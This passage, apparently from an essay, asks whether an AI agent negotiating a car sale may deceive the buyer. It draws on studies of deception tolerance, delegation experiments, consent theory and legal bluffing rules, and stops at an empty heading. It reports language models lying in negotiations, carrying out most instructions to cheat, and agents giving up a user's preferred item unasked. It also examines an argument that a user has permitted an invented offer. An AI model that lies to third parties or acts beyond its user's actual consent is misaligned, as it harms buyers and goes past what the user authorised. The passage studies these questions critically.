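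Tolerance for deception is not one of these values. An agent could infer a user's view of invented offers from a country's individualism score only if the two were reliably linked, and negotiation research has a poor record of establishing such links. In *Lacking pluralism?*, Schoen reviewed more than 30 years of studies that used cultural dimensions to explain how people negotiate. Of the 113 findings that could be assigned to a stage of negotiation, 82 relied on a single dimension, Hofstede's individualism, and they contradicted each other on basic points. Some linked high individualism to competitive strategies and others to cooperative ones, and findings about sharing information also conflicted.

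The review counted only statistically significant results and confirmed hypotheses, so it left out studies in which individualism had no predictive value. The full evidence may be even weaker. The surveys of deceptive tactics in China, Canada and the United States are better evidence because they measured attitudes toward deception directly rather than inferring them from a general value such as individualism.

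### What people believe about other nations

An agent or its designer may have no survey for the user's country and rely on general impressions of how honest people there are. Hugh-Jones (2016) tested such impressions in *Honesty, beliefs about honesty, and economic growth in 15 countries*. About 1,500 members of online survey panels flipped a coin in private and earned $3 or $5 if they reported heads. As in the die-roll experiment, lying could be detected only in group totals, here as a share of reported heads above 50 percent. Participants then guessed how many people out of 100 in one randomly chosen country had reported heads.

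Participants' guesses had no significant positive relation to the truth, and the estimated relation was slightly negative. Fewer than one in four people came within ten percentage points, and offering a $2 reward for doing so did not help. Participants who had reported heads guessed about four points higher than those who had reported tails, perhaps because they projected their own conduct onto others. Participants were also more pessimistic about their compatriots than about foreigners.

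In a bribery game across 18 nations, Dorrough et al. (2023, *Conditional bribery*) found that people widely agreed about which nations would accept bribes, but these expectations correlated negatively with what players from those nations did. A national reputation can therefore be wrong even when most people share it. A language model may have learned the same errors from what people write about nations.

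A country's average can also depend on the test. Hugh-Jones gave the same participants a music quiz with questions that were nearly impossible to answer without looking them up, which they had been told not to do. Japan was among the four least honest countries on the coin flip but the most honest on the quiz. He suggests that Japanese participants may have seen the coin flip as gambling, most of which is illegal in Japan, and cared less about honesty in a game they already thought improper. Across the 15 countries, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.25 and not statistically significant, although individuals who cheated on one were more likely to cheat on the other. A country's rank on either test is therefore a weak basis for predicting how someone from that country will sell a car.

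### When a weak cue is better than none

Nationality is a weak cue to a person's attitudes, but if an agent had to guess the attitudes of thousands of users and knew only their nationalities, accurate country data would reduce its average error. A company could also reasonably use such data to estimate how many of its users in each country would object to invented offers, because errors about individuals largely cancel out in a total.

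For a single user they do not cancel out, and the reply holds only under narrower conditions. The average has to be measured, since popular impressions were no better than guesswork in the coin-flip study, and it has to apply to the matter in hand. In *Mapping societal trust and trust in negotiations*, Yao and Brett (2021) studied 910 senior managers from 58 nations or regions to see whether people from high-trust societies are more trusting in negotiations. Their attitudes were more trusting only where norms about face, meaning the protection of one's public standing, were weak. Their behaviour, such as sharing information, was more trusting only where negotiators thought analytically rather than holistically. Yao and Brett concluded that a negotiator's trust can be inferred from their society's trust only in Western societies.

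Nationality also matters only if it could change what the agent does. Suppose the agent will invent a rival offer only if there is more than a 50 percent chance that the user rates that tactic 5 or higher. With the figures in the table, the probability is 17 percent for an American user and 40 percent for a Chinese user, so the agent should not invent an offer for either. Nationality would change the decision only if the threshold were between 17 and 40 percent, and the agent would then lie for Chinese users even though most of them would not rate the tactic that high. Many users in both countries might rate a high asking price 5 or higher, but the surveys comparing China with English-speaking countries found the least disagreement about that kind of tactic, so nationality would probably not change the decision there either.

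Relying on nationality becomes stereotyping when the agent treats the average as a fact about the user, or keeps using it after the user has given evidence against it. If a Chinese user writes, "Please be straight with people about the accident", the agent should give that request more weight than any survey of Chinese people. McSweeney retells a report that the chairman of the carmaker DaimlerChrysler decided against appointing a Japanese manager to a plant in India because he believed that "Shinto culture" and "Hindu culture" did not go together. The plant's workers were mainly Muslims. The chairman had labelled both sides by nationality and, at least for the workers, had not checked whether the label was accurate.

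Even an accurate average can lead an agent to wrong someone. Suppose a Chinese user and an American user both rate the acceptability of invented offers at 2 out of 7 and give their agents the same instruction. If the agents go by nationality, the Chinese user's agent may lie to a neighbour in her name while the American's does not, though nothing either user said or did would explain the difference.

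The inference would also harm other people. De Cremer warns in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Are your negotiation tactics ethical?* (2016) that people from a country with a poor reputation may face less ethical treatment from foreign negotiators, however honest they are. Agents that lied more often for users from such countries would make that reputation worse. For example, buyers would see more invented offers from Chinese sellers' accounts and come to expect them, even if the sellers had never wanted their agents to lie.

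## What people allow an AI agent to do for them

An agent that can learn little from its user's nationality could use the more direct evidence of what people say they would let an agent do. Their answers may be stricter or more lenient than their ratings of what is appropriate or what they would do themselves.

*The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Mell, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) adapted the SINS scale into the Agent Negotiation Tactics Inventory (ANTI) to measure what people would authorise an agent to do. Respondents rate 17 things an agent might do from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). Mell and colleagues also describe the inventory as a kind of programming language, since a user's ratings could limit what the agent does.

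The tactics form five subscales. The averages below come from three studies of Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first two studies, some participants rated what they would do themselves, so only the last column consists entirely of answers about an agent.

| Subscale (number of tactics) | Example | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
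|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tough bargaining (3) | Opening with an extreme demand | 5.18 | 5.23 | 4.96 |
| Withholding (3) | Hiding the user's bottom line | 5.09 | 5.12 | 5.19 |
| Positive emotion (4) | Expressing sympathy with the opponent | 4.87 | 5.14 | 5.23 |
| Misrepresentation (3) | Exaggerating the user's alternatives | 3.69 | 3.54 | 3.77 |
| Negative emotion (4) | Expressing anger to win concessions | 3.40 | 3.20 | 3.72 |

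People were fairly willing to let an agent withhold information (averages of about 5.1) and less willing to let it misrepresent (about 3.7). The withholding subscale fills a gap in the SINS scale, but two of its three tactics concern the user's own priorities and bottom line. Only the third, not disclosing information that might strengthen the opponent's position, could include withholding the fact of a collision, and respondents may have had something milder in mind, such as a seller's deadline.

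The misrepresentation subscale only partly fits the car sale. Inventing an $8,800 offer is an extreme way of exaggerating the user's alternatives. Another tactic, denying valid information that the opponent has, would cover a false accident history only if the buyer already had evidence of the collision. No tactic on the list is a false promise, so the ANTI doesn't measure whether people would let an agent falsely promise new brakes.

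### What the deception score includes

For most of their analysis, Mell and colleagues averaged ten tactics into a single "deception" score. Three of the tactics were for misrepresentation, three for withholding and four for negative emotion. People who authorised one of these tactics tended to authorise the others (Cronbach's alpha = 0.88), but only the three misrepresentation tactics involve misstating or denying something.

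This matters for someone like Ruth, the hypothetical haggler who would be appalled if her agent denied the collision. Suppose she rates each withholding tactic 6, each show of negative emotion 5 and each misrepresentation 1. Although she would never authorise a false statement, her deception score would be 4.1, almost exactly the average among people programming an agent.

The score also leaves out some tactics that can mislead. Pretending to be in no hurry counts as tough bargaining. Making the opponent think the agent likes them personally counts as positive emotion, which Mell and colleagues treat as a way of building rapport. A buyer who later learned that the friendly seller was a program might feel misled.

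### How many people lean each way

Participants in the first study who imagined programming an agent had an average deception score of 4.17, with a standard deviation of 1.29. Suppose that a score of 5 or more means leaning clearly towards authorising these tactics, and 3 or less means leaning clearly against. If the scores follow a bell curve, the shares are:

share at 5 or more = 1 − Φ((5 − 4.17) / 1.29) ≈ 0.26

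share at 3 or less = Φ((3 − 4.17) / 1.29) ≈ 0.18

The remaining 56 percent have no clear leaning on the combined score. Mell, Lucas and Gratch's *Welcome to the Real World*, an earlier report on the third study, gives standard errors for the withholding and misrepresentation subscales, so the same calculation can be done for each. Multiplying the standard errors by the square root of the number of participants gives standard deviations of about 1.5 for withholding and 1.7 for misrepresentation.

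| What people rated for an agent | Average | Standard deviation | Clearly against (3 or less) | In between | Clearly towards (5 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined deception score (Study 1) | 4.17 | 1.29 | 18% | 56% | 26% |
| Withholding (Study 3) | 5.19 | about 1.5 | 7% | 38% | 55% |
| Misrepresentation (Study 3) | 3.77 | about 1.7 | 32% | 44% | 24% |

These estimates are rough because a seven-point scale cuts off both ends of the curve, but they show a difference that the combined score hides. More than half of these people clearly leaned towards authorising an agent to hide their bottom line. About a quarter clearly leaned towards authorising it to misrepresent their position, and about a third clearly leaned against.

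Existing models lie without that authorisation. *PieArena* (2026) measured how often language models lied in realistic negotiation scenarios and found rates from about 11 percent for Grok 4 to about 40 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A user who picks a model for its price or speed may therefore unknowingly be choosing how often the agent lies.

### Negotiating in person and through an agent

In their first study, Mell and colleagues asked 741 people to imagine negotiating over something important, such as a car, a home or the terms of a new business. Some imagined negotiating themselves, and others imagined programming an agent to do it. Everyone then rated the same tactics. The average deception score was 3.86 among people negotiating for themselves and 4.17 among those programming an agent.

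The difference was statistically significant but small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. The two groups' scores overlap by about 90 percent, and whether people negotiate themselves or through an agent accounts for about 1.5 percent of the variation. By the same estimate as before, delegating raises the share of people who lean clearly towards these tactics from 18 to 26 percent.

Mell and colleagues compared the two groups only on the combined score, so the rise may have little to do with lies. An increase of 0.31 in the average of ten ratings is 3.1 points in total. That could happen if people rated each withholding tactic one point higher for an agent but were just as strict about false statements.

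Inexperienced negotiators accounted for most of the difference. Among people who imagined negotiating themselves, those who considered themselves more experienced accepted more deception, but novices programming an agent were nearly as permissive as experts doing the same. Mell and colleagues connect this to social distance, the idea that people care less about fair play when they are further removed from the other side. Some novices may also be like the shy seller, who could not feign indifference in person.

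The second study, with 173 people, had a similar result (4.00 for an agent and 3.74 for oneself), but the difference was not statistically significant. A study of that size would detect an effect as large as the first study's only a little more than a third of the time, so the result is weak evidence either way.

The second study also asked how pleasant people's past negotiations had been. Among people with equal experience, those with less pleasant memories of negotiating accepted more deception. Without accounting for experience, pleasantness and tolerance for deception appeared unrelated, because experienced negotiators had more pleasant memories and also accepted more deception.

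### Ten minutes with a tough opponent

In their third study, Mell and colleagues gave people a bad experience to see whether it changed their instructions. Participants imagined that they had just bought negotiating software and filled in the ANTI to program it. They then spent ten minutes dividing 20 items with what they believed was another participant's agent, and filled in the ANTI again.

The opponent had four versions. Two opened by demanding nearly everything and gave ground slowly, while the other two made fair offers throughout. Each pair had one polite version and one rude one. If a participant complained "Your offer sucks!", the rude, fair version replied, "Well, so does your face!" None of the four lied or withheld information.

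| Opponent | Deception score before | Deception score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tough (110 people) | 4.10 | 4.32 | +0.22, not significant |
| Fair (80 people) | 4.30 | 3.99 | −0.31, significant |

The change in people's willingness to deceive differed significantly between tough and fair opponents, while rudeness made no reliable difference. Mell and colleagues emphasise that hard bargaining made people more willing to deceive, but on the combined score the evidence is stronger that willingness fell after a fair negotiation.

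The separate subscales support their emphasis better than the combined score does. In *Welcome to the Real World*, Mell and colleagues reported that average willingness to authorise misrepresentation rose from 3.63 to 4.09 after a tough opponent and hardly changed after a fair one. Willingness to authorise withholding information fell in both groups, from 5.19 to 4.91 overall. The combined score therefore mixed the rise for misrepresentation with the fall for withholding.

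There are two reasons for caution. The groups already differed by 0.20 points before they negotiated, and the 0.33-point gap afterwards, taken alone, could easily be due to chance. The fair group also ended up much smaller, although participants were equally likely to meet each opponent. The fair opponents left most items undecided until late, so more of those negotiations may have run out of time, and the people who finished may have been unusually cooperative.

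If the effect is real, a user's settings partly reflect their most recent negotiation. Someone who has just received insulting offers might allow an agent to do more than they would have allowed before. Agents may also attract such offers. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) found that players labelled as AI in a bargaining game with 2,234 participants earned about 18 percent less than those labelled as human, although all the players were people. The gap also appeared when the instructions described the AI as acting on behalf of a human.

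### Evidence that agents make people fairer

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) had concluded in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* that people care more about fairness when they program an agent. Mell and colleagues, who included Gratch, therefore had reason to expect the opposite of what they found.

Most of de Melo and colleagues' evidence comes from two games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a prize, here 20 lottery tickets, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the proposal is rejected, both players get nothing. In the impunity game, a player who rejects the proposal gets nothing, but the proposer still keeps their own share. Across the two games, people offered 7.22 tickets on average when they programmed an agent to make the offer and 6.39 when they made it themselves.

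People also rejected unfair offers more often when they acted through an agent. When the other side offered only two or three of the 20 tickets, 62 percent of the people playing directly accepted, but only 39 percent of those programming an agent told it to accept.

Another experiment with 300 people tested whether the agent was necessary for this effect. Some participants had no agent but stated in advance how they would respond to every possible offer. They accepted 46 percent of the unfair offers, compared with 45 percent for people who programmed an agent and 60 percent for people who responded on the spot. The extra strictness therefore seems to come from deciding in advance.

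That result may explain much of the apparent conflict. In the games, people who programmed an agent planned ahead, while those who played directly reacted to an offer in front of them. In Mell and colleagues' first study, everyone filled in a questionnaire about a future negotiation, so both groups were planning ahead and the comparison isolates the effect of having something else negotiate. Handing over the negotiation may make people slightly more permissive, even though planning ahead may make them fairer.

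The studies also measured different things. A person can want an even division and see nothing wrong with hiding their bottom line to get it. In de Melo and colleagues' fourth experiment, 96 people tried to sell a batch of mobile phones to a buyer who made poor offers and barely improved them. Only 23 percent of those using an agent reached a deal, compared with 44 percent of those negotiating directly, and the agents' final demands were much higher. Someone who wants an agent to hold firm against an unfair buyer might well authorise it to conceal the bottom line and act disappointed, both of which raise the ANTI deception score.

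Mell and colleagues suggest another explanation. Participants in the games had to specify a response to every possible offer, which may have made them think about fairness, whereas a tactic described in general terms is easier to excuse. No experiment has compared the two formats directly. If the explanation is right, the user selling the car is in the riskier position, because "whatever it takes" is more general than anything on the ANTI.

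Other research on delegation is also divided. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* supports the claim in its title, but it also cites an experiment in which people choosing a human agent to divide money tended to pick those who gave away the least.

### Naming a goal and leaving out the means

The way a person instructs an agent can matter much more than whether they use one. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had participants watch ten die rolls on a screen and earn one cent for each point reported. Reporting a six every time therefore paid the most. In the first study, 597 people were randomly divided into four groups:

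- some reported the rolls themselves;
- some wrote rules for a program, stating which number to report for each possible roll;
- some trained the program by choosing one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, partly dishonest or always six;
- some set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

About 95 percent were honest when they reported for themselves. The share fell to about 75 percent with rules, 50 percent with training examples and 15 percent with the dial. A second study of 801 people let those offered a program decline to use it. The results among those who delegated were nearly the same.

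The figure for the dial is weaker evidence of dishonesty than it appears. Köbis and colleagues counted six of the seven positions as cheating, all except "maximize accuracy". If everyone had chosen a position at random, about 14 percent would have been counted as honest, close to the share observed. Some participants may have treated the dial as an ordinary preference slider and chosen a compromise. That explanation fits the rules group less well, because writing a dishonest rule meant typing a false number.

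When people wrote instructions in their own words, as users of current agents do, cheating was closer to the level seen with explicit rules. About 25 percent of the instructions that 390 people wrote asked for some dishonesty, by the writers' own account. People did not ask for more dishonesty from a machine than from a human agent. But in a version about declaring income for tax, they asked for slightly more from the machine. On average, they intended it to declare 83 percent of their income, compared with 85 percent for a human.

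Independent raters classified 40 percent of the die-roll instructions as requests to cheat, more than the writers themselves reported. Some writers may have been embarrassed to admit what they wanted, but others may have meant something innocent that sounded like permission to cheat. If they did, an agent that treats "whatever it takes" as permission could be making the same mistake as the raters.

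Human agents might also refuse to cheat more often than AI agents do. They carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while the language models carried out roughly 60 to 95 percent. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions.

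### A wish to cheat or a wish not to know

People who choose a vague instruction may want the agent to cheat, or they may want the extra money without having to know how the agent gets it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes the first view of the die-roll results, describing people as preferring agents that cheat covertly when dishonesty is implicit in the agents' design. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) is closer to the second, attributing the effect to ambiguity, which people can use to justify misconduct to themselves.

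Some evidence suggests that people wanted to cheat. In the die-roll task, the only way to earn more was to report false numbers, so the meaning of "maximize profit" was fairly obvious. When Köbis and colleagues showed people the agents' past reports and let them choose among the agents, people preferred the dishonest ones.

But people who already wanted to cheat can't explain the differences between the groups. Participants were assigned a method at random, so each group should have had about the same share of such people. Only 5 percent cheated when reporting for themselves, and 25 percent when they had to write a rule, so most of the people who moved the dial away from accuracy would probably have been honest if they had needed to spell out a lie. Köbis and colleagues suggest that vague methods make cheating feel less wrong because people can profit without telling the machine exactly what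 to do.

A vague instruction lets people who want both the money and a clear conscience avoid choosing between them. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt and responsibility afterwards but found no clear pattern in the answers. A more direct test would show people the false reports their setting was about to produce and let them change it. Those who wanted to cheat would leave the setting alone, while those who had preferred not to know would have to decide whether to keep it.

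A vague instruction is weaker evidence that the user wants either honesty or deception in the car sale than in the die-roll task, because the car sale offers honest ways to earn more and the die-roll task does not. The participants who wrote their own instructions had also just watched videos of honest and dishonest reporting, so they knew that cheating was an option, while the user selling the car has been shown nothing similar.

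### What other people expect of the agent

People may also care whether others would find their agent's conduct acceptable. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) studied the norms that 2,658 participants in the United Kingdom and the United States applied to language models acting for someone. Participants rated how socially appropriate various decisions were and could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, which encouraged them to report the shared norm rather than their own opinion.

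The 1,153 British participants judged ways of dividing £10 between two people, where the recipient had no say. They considered an equal split the most appropriate, whether a person or a language model made the decision. But they rated every selfish split as less appropriate when a model made it on someone's behalf. For example, giving away £4 and keeping £6 scored about 0.2 points lower for a model than for a person, on a scale from −1 to 1.

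The equal split also scored about 0.2 points lower when a model chose it. A stricter standard of fairness can't explain that, so part of the difference may be discomfort with a machine dividing money at all. However, participants in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* generally considered it appropriate to openly delegate decisions to a language model.

The 1,505 American participants found it as appropriate for a model to reject an ultimatum game offer on someone's behalf as for a person to do so. They also found it more appropriate to reject a very generous offer when a model had made it than when a person had. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't want a model to be too generous with the money of the person it represents. By that standard, even an honest agent would serve the user badly if it opened the car sale by announcing the user's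 $7,000 bottom line.

These experiments were about dividing money, and nobody in them could lie. An agent could split a sum evenly after lying about its size, or drive a hard bargain without saying anything false. The participants were also judging agents that acted for other people, whereas the ANTI asks people what they would authorise for their own benefit. Someone who disapproves of a stranger's greedy agent may still want one when selling their own car.

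## Whether approving of a tactic amounts to consent

An AI agent may have better evidence about its user than any survey. For example, Owen, who sees a seller's claims as part of bargaining, told his agent last month that there was nothing wrong with inventing a rival offer. Today he asks it to sell his car and "get the best price, whatever it takes". A buyer is hesitating at $8,200, and the agent is deciding whether to mention an $8,800 offer that nobody has made.

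The agent could argue that it has permission:

1. Owen regards inventing a rival offer as acceptable.
2. His instruction leaves the choice of means to the agent.
3. Anyone who finds a means acceptable and leaves the means open has permitted it.

If all three premises are true, Owen has permitted the lie. Someone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to say which premise is false.

### What Owen's approval covers

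Owen's statement that there is "nothing wrong with it" leaves his opinion unclear, because he could mean that he would do it, that he wouldn't blame a seller who did, or only that everyone does it and complaining is pointless. People who have bought several cars from dealers may well say it out of resignation and have no wish to behave like a dealer themselves.

Owen also approved of a general kind of tactic, but the agent has to use it in a particular conversation. If the buyer asks who made the other offer, the agent must either back down or invent a person. If the buyer then asks why the car hasn't gone to that person, the agent needs another story. Owen's remark may have covered only the initial claim that there was another offer, not what the agent says to defend it.

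Owen also made the remark in passing, a month ago. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the new version requires models to keep what a user said separate from what the models inferred, and not to treat a request made in one context as a standing preference unless the user says it is one. There is even less reason to treat Owen's remark as a standing preference, since it wasn't a request.

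The premise is still true of some people, who think a seller may invent an offer and would say so if questioned closely. For them, whether the argument succeeds depends on the other two premises.

### What "whatever it takes" hands over

Nobody would read the instruction as letting the agent threaten the buyer or add Owen's bicycle to the deal, though its literal wording allows both. Similarly, someone who says "everyone has gone home" means everyone in the office and relies on the listener to infer that limit. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) gives an example of a model that fails to infer such a limit when a user asks it to "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all the files.

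Owen therefore left open the methods he would recognise as ways of selling a car. These may well include invented offers, since he considers them ordinary bargaining. Ruth would be appalled if her agent denied the collision, so she could type the same words and leave much less open. The instruction therefore adds less to the argument than it seems to, because its scope already depends partly on the person's opinion of such tactics, which the agent was going to combine with it.

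An agent that works unsupervised also doesn't necessarily have discretion over its tactics. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents based on its model Claude traded employees' belongings over the company's messaging system. Once trading began, the agents didn't consult the employees during a bidding war or ask them to approve a deal. The employees had handed over many decisions, but accepting that arrangement is not the same as giving an agent permission to lie to their colleagues.

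An agent can also overstep its discretion by being generous. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026) describes a later Anthropic experiment in which employees gave their agents ranked lists of books they wanted. Some agents deliberately settled for a book lower on their own user's list so that every agent could get one. A user might be charmed or annoyed by this, but in ranking the books, the user had not asked the agent to give up a better one for a stranger's sake.

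### Four things people call consent

The argument depends mostly on the premise that approval plus discretion amounts to permission. To test this premise, we need to distinguish four things that people call consent.

| Kind | What has happened | In the car sale |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | The person has said yes to this kind of act | Owen writes, "Tell them you've got another offer" |
| Tacit | The person has said yes by conduct, for example by staying silent when silence clearly counts as agreement | The agent writes that it will mention an $8,800 offer at noon unless Owen objects, and Owen reads this and lets noon pass |
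| Presumed | Nobody has asked, and someone acts on a guess about what the person would say | The agent mentions the offer because it expects that Owen won't mind |
| Hypothetical | Nobody has asked, and someone argues that the person would have agreed in suitable conditions | The agent reasons that Owen would have said yes if he had considered the matter calmly beforehand |

Tacit consent is actual consent given without words. The philosopher A. John Simmons argued in *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation* (1976) that silence amounts to consent only under certain conditions. Among other things, the silent person must know that their agreement is in question and have a reasonable opportunity and an easy way to object. Owen was thinking about the car and did not know that anyone was waiting for his view on the $8,800 offer, so his silence about lying was not tacit consent.

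That leaves presumed and hypothetical consent, which are both predictions. Ronald Dworkin explained the weakness of the hypothetical kind in *The Original Position* (1973), a critique of John Rawls's argument that just principles are those people would choose without knowing their own place in society. Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He imagined owning a painting whose value he didn't know. On Monday he would have sold it for $100 if asked. On Tuesday he learned it was valuable. It would plainly be unfair to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have agreed to on Monday.

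Dworkin thought hypothetical agreements had some use. The fact that everyone would have agreed to an arrangement can draw attention to a reason for thinking it fair, but the imaginary agreement adds nothing to that reason. In the car sale, the reason would be that Owen gains a few hundred dollars. That is a reason for him to agree, but he may weigh it against others the agent knows nothing about.

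OpenAI's current Model Spec contains a similar principle, in a passage that *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. When users might regret a choice, such as sending an angry email, the model may help them reflect, but it should not treat its own forecast as "a decision the user has already made". The passage is meant to prevent paternalism, in which models overrule people for their own good. A model could make the same mistake by predicting that a user would be happy to lie and treating that prediction as the user's decision.

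### Approving in general and refusing here

A person can think it acceptable for friends to borrow each other's cars without having lent theirs to anyone. Approval is an opinion about a kind of act, whereas permission has to be given by someone and changes what a particular person may do. This difference alone makes the third premise doubtful, and two versions of Owen's sale show that the difference matters in practice.

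In one case, the hesitating buyer turns out to live three doors away. Owen still approves of inventing a rival offer and would do it to a stranger, but he says he wouldn't do it in this sale. He will be running into this man for the next ten years, and the man may mention the rival buyer to someone who knows there wasn't one.

In the other, the buyer is a stranger, but the agent writes from Owen's account, under his name and photograph. Owen has always thought of the invented offer as something said in person beside the car and soon forgotten. Now the buyer has it in writing and can show it to anyone. Owen might also feel wronged when software lies in his name, even if he considers it his own business when he chooses to lie.

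In both versions, Owen finds the means acceptable and has left them open, yet he hasn't permitted the lie, so the third premise is false as it stands.

A defender can repair the premise by adding a condition: whoever finds a means acceptable, leaves it open *and would not object to it in this case* has permitted it. This is more plausible, and it deals with the case of the neighbour. However, the agent now needs to know that Owen has no objection to this lie, to this buyer, from this account. His general opinion about invented offers no longer settles the matter. The repaired premise may be true, unlike the original, but it no longer fits the evidence, because neither a questionnaire nor a passing remark can show that the added condition holds.

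### The reply from ordinary delegation

A good reply is that nobody could delegate anything under such a strict standard. Owen never agreed to the agent's choice of photographs, its description of the seats as "well kept", or its decision to answer the most promising buyer first. Every agent acts on guesses about what the principal would say, and principals want this because they don't want to be asked about everything. The defender therefore asks why presumed consent is good enough for the photographs but not for the invented offer.

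The reply is right that presumed consent is often enough, but it is less clear that it always is. The ordinary cases have features that the lie lacks: almost everyone would give the same answer about the milk, a wrong guess does little harm and the agent can correct it, and hardly anyone would be offended at not being asked.

A high asking price has the same features. Survey respondents rate the acceptability of such openings well above the midpoint on average, and if Owen dislikes the figure he can change it the same evening. People disagree about whether the invented offer is acceptable, and the agent can't take it back without admitting the lie. Many principals would also mind not having been asked, including some who would have said yes. Feigning indifference to a good offer falls between the two. Most people tolerate it fairly well, and an agent that guesses wrong usually does no worse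 than irritate a buyer.

OpenAI's rules for its models make a comparable distinction between two kinds of default. In the October 2025 version, context alone can override a "guideline". A user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing, because realistic pirates swear. A "user-level" default stays in force until a user or developer explicitly overrides it. The revised version adds an example, which KIberblick describes, of an agent that has standing permission to pay a user's bills automatically in ordinary cases but checks with the user when the payee's bank details have changed.

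So the defender has to show that lying comes with selling a car as swearing comes with the pirate. It may for some sellers, but others try to get the best price through patience and good photographs.

The reply also depends on unstated safeguards in human delegation. Someone who asks a brother-in-law to sell a car knows him and has probably considered how scrupulous he is. The brother-in-law has his own reputation to think about and may refuse to lie. The human agents in Köbis and colleagues' experiments refused dishonest instructions more often than language models did. When a principal leaves the means open to a person like that, the choice of person is some evidence of which means the principal expects, and much stronger evidence than the choice of an app.

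### Is bluffing simply part of the game?

Another argument doesn't depend on what Owen in particular would say. Suppose he is playing poker and asks a friend to take over his hand while he answers the phone. She doesn't need to ask whether she may bluff, because bluffing is part of poker and he has asked her to play. If bargaining is the same kind of activity, asking an agent to negotiate includes permission to bluff.

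Albert Carr's *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (1968) made the comparison between business and poker famous. Carr argued that a statement stops being a falsehood when everyone involved understands that nobody expects the truth. In his view, business, like poker, has its own ethics, different from those of private life, which call for distrust of the other player and ignore the claims of friendship. He also thought the game had limits, as in poker, where a player may bluff but may not keep an ace up his sleeve.

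James J. White, a law professor at the University of Michigan, applied the comparison to lawyers in *Machiavelli and the Bar* (1980). He wrote that a negotiator must be fair and truthful while also misleading the opponent. He considered misleading the other side about one's real settling point the essence of negotiation, so a rule against it would forbid negotiation itself. In his view, good negotiators differed from bad ones in their ability to mislead without being misled.

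If Carr and White are right, Owen's agent has his actual consent, which is better than presumed consent. A person who joins a game knowing its rules tacitly accepts them, so Owen would have consented without saying so. The buyer would have accepted the rules too.

But the argument works only if there is one set of rules and both sides know it. Poker players can look up their rules, so they know that a large bet on a weak hand is a bluff and that a marked card is cheating. A seller might compare an invented $8,800 offer to the large bet, since it exaggerates the strength of his position, while a buyer who rushed to the bank because of it might compare it to the marked card. The analogy doesn't settle which comparison is right, and Carr's claim that friendship doesn't count doesn't help a man selling to his neighbour.

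White himself thought that expectations varied with the subject of the negotiation, and suspected that lawyers in a small, homogeneous community would expect more candour from each other than lawyers in a large, mixed one. He admitted that he had only anecdotes to support this. Surveys in the following decades provided better evidence of variation, at least between countries and between individuals.

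### A profession with a written rule

Lawyers are a favourable test for the idea of a shared convention because they negotiate for a living, study professional ethics in law school and, unlike used-car buyers, have a written rule. Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which individual states adopt in their own versions, forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. It also requires them to disclose a material fact when silence would assist a client's crime or fraud, unless their duty of confidentiality forbids it.

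An official comment then allows some bluffing because, under "generally accepted conventions in negotiation", people do not ordinarily take certain statements as statements of material fact. The comment lists estimates of price or value, and a party's intentions about what settlement would be acceptable. A lawyer selling Owen's car could therefore probably say he wouldn't dream of taking less than $8,500, but could not deny the collision. The comment does not mention invented rival offers.

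For *In Settlement Talks, Does Telling the Truth Have Its Limits?* (1988), the legal journalist Larry Lempert put concrete cases to 15 experts, most of them law professors or experienced litigators. In one case, a client has authorised a lawyer to settle for a certain sum, and the opposing lawyer asks directly whether the lawyer has that authority. Seven experts thought the lawyer may say no, six did not, and two gave qualified answers. Nearly all of them thought a lawyer may not call a client disabled while knowing that she is out skiing.

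Fifteen hand-picked people can't show how common each view is among lawyers, but they are enough to show that experts can read the same rule differently. The case about authority is very close to what the comment permits. "My client won't pay that much" is about intentions. "I have no authority to pay that much" conveys almost the same thing to the other side, but it can be read as a factual claim about whether a past conversation took place. An AI agent could slip from "He won't go below $8,500" to "He's told me I can't go below $8,500" without noticing.

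Art Hinshaw and Jess Alberts used a much larger sample in *Doing the Right Thing* (2011). More than 700 practising lawyers read about a client who believed a former partner had infected him with a serious disease. The client then learned he did not have it, but wanted his lawyer to negotiate a settlement without revealing this. Hinshaw and Alberts considered agreeing to this a clear breach of Rule 4.1. About half the lawyers said they would refuse, roughly 30 percent said they would agree, and the rest gave no definite answer.

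This is weaker evidence about conventions than it appears, because the lawyers were asked what they would do, and some of the 30 percent may have known that they would be breaking the rule. Others may have misunderstood it, perhaps because they thought silence could never count as misrepresentation. Either way, the result is a problem for the convention argument. If the lawyers misunderstood the rule, writing a convention down and teaching it doesn't ensure that people know it. If they understood it and would have ignored it, a counterpart can't safely assume that the other side is following the published rules.

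A weaker form of the convention argument holds. Almost everyone who has bought a used car knows that the asking price is negotiable and that the seller won't volunteer a bottom line. An agent can rely on those customs, but they involve no false statement, so they are little help with the $8,800 offer. Two American litigators could not be relied on to agree about whether lying about a bottom line is acceptable, and they have more in common than a seller who has never haggled and a buyer who found the listing online.

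### What the buyer is owed

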